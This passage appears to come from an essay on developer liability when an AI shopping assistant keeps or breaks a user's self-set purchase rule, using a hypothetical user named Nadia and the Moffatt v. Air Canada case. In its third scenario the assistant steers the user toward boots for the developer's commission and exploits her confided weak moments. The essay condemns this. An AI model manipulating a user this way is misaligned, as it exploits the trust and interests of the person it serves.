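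None of these studies tests an assistant that stays neutral and follows a user's changing instructions, so they don't show the effects of deference itself. A developer could run such a test with volunteers who have all set a rule like Nadia's, randomly assigning them to agents that either obey the latest order, remind them of their rule, wait until morning, or apply a limit they can change for the next day. The developer could then compare how many purchases each group returns and how many people renew their rules. If people with binding limits renewed them much more often than the others renewed their rules, that would be a good reason to offer such limits, but not to impose them on people who had never asked for them.

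### Who pays for the boots

Suppose the agent orders the boots and Nadia regrets the purchase on Wednesday. If the agent reminded her of Sunday's rule and she told it to go ahead, she had a good opportunity to avoid buying them. The developer can then fairly leave her to pay the £6 for returning them, even though her preferences conflicted.

If the developer advertised the midnight rule as binding and the agent ignored it, the purchase is still Nadia's choice. But she relied on a promise, like the gambler whose casino let her in, so the developer should pay for the return, and for the boots if the shop won't take them back. The developer should also pay if the agent ordered the wrong size, because Nadia never chose those boots.

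The third possibility is that nobody broke Sunday's rule, but the agent spent Monday evening recommending boots because its developer earned a commission, which led her to order at 11:55 p.m. The developer knew when she was likely to give in and used what she had told it in confidence. It should bear the loss if she wants to return the boots, but she should be free to keep them.

A developer can't avoid these costs by saying that the assistant acted on its own. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had relied on a false statement by the airline's chatbot about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a British Columbia tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. The case concerned false information, which is the easiest kind of influence to prove. Anthropic describes itself as "ultimately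 responsible for Claude" to explain why Claude should trust it more than other parties, not to promise users compensation.

Proof may be easier with assistants than with shops, because assistants usually leave a written record of what they recommended and when. Nadia should be able to see that record, including any payment that influenced a recommendation. Developers could then refund a purchase that broke a user's own rule if the assistant hadn't reminded her of the rule, and nobody would have to decide what she really wanted.

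A refund is much less help to someone who lost her relationship with her sister after sending her a message that an assistant wrote. The developer can't restore the relationship, and it would be hard to put a price on it. For harm of this kind, a developer has to meet its obligations mostly through how the assistant advises people before they act.
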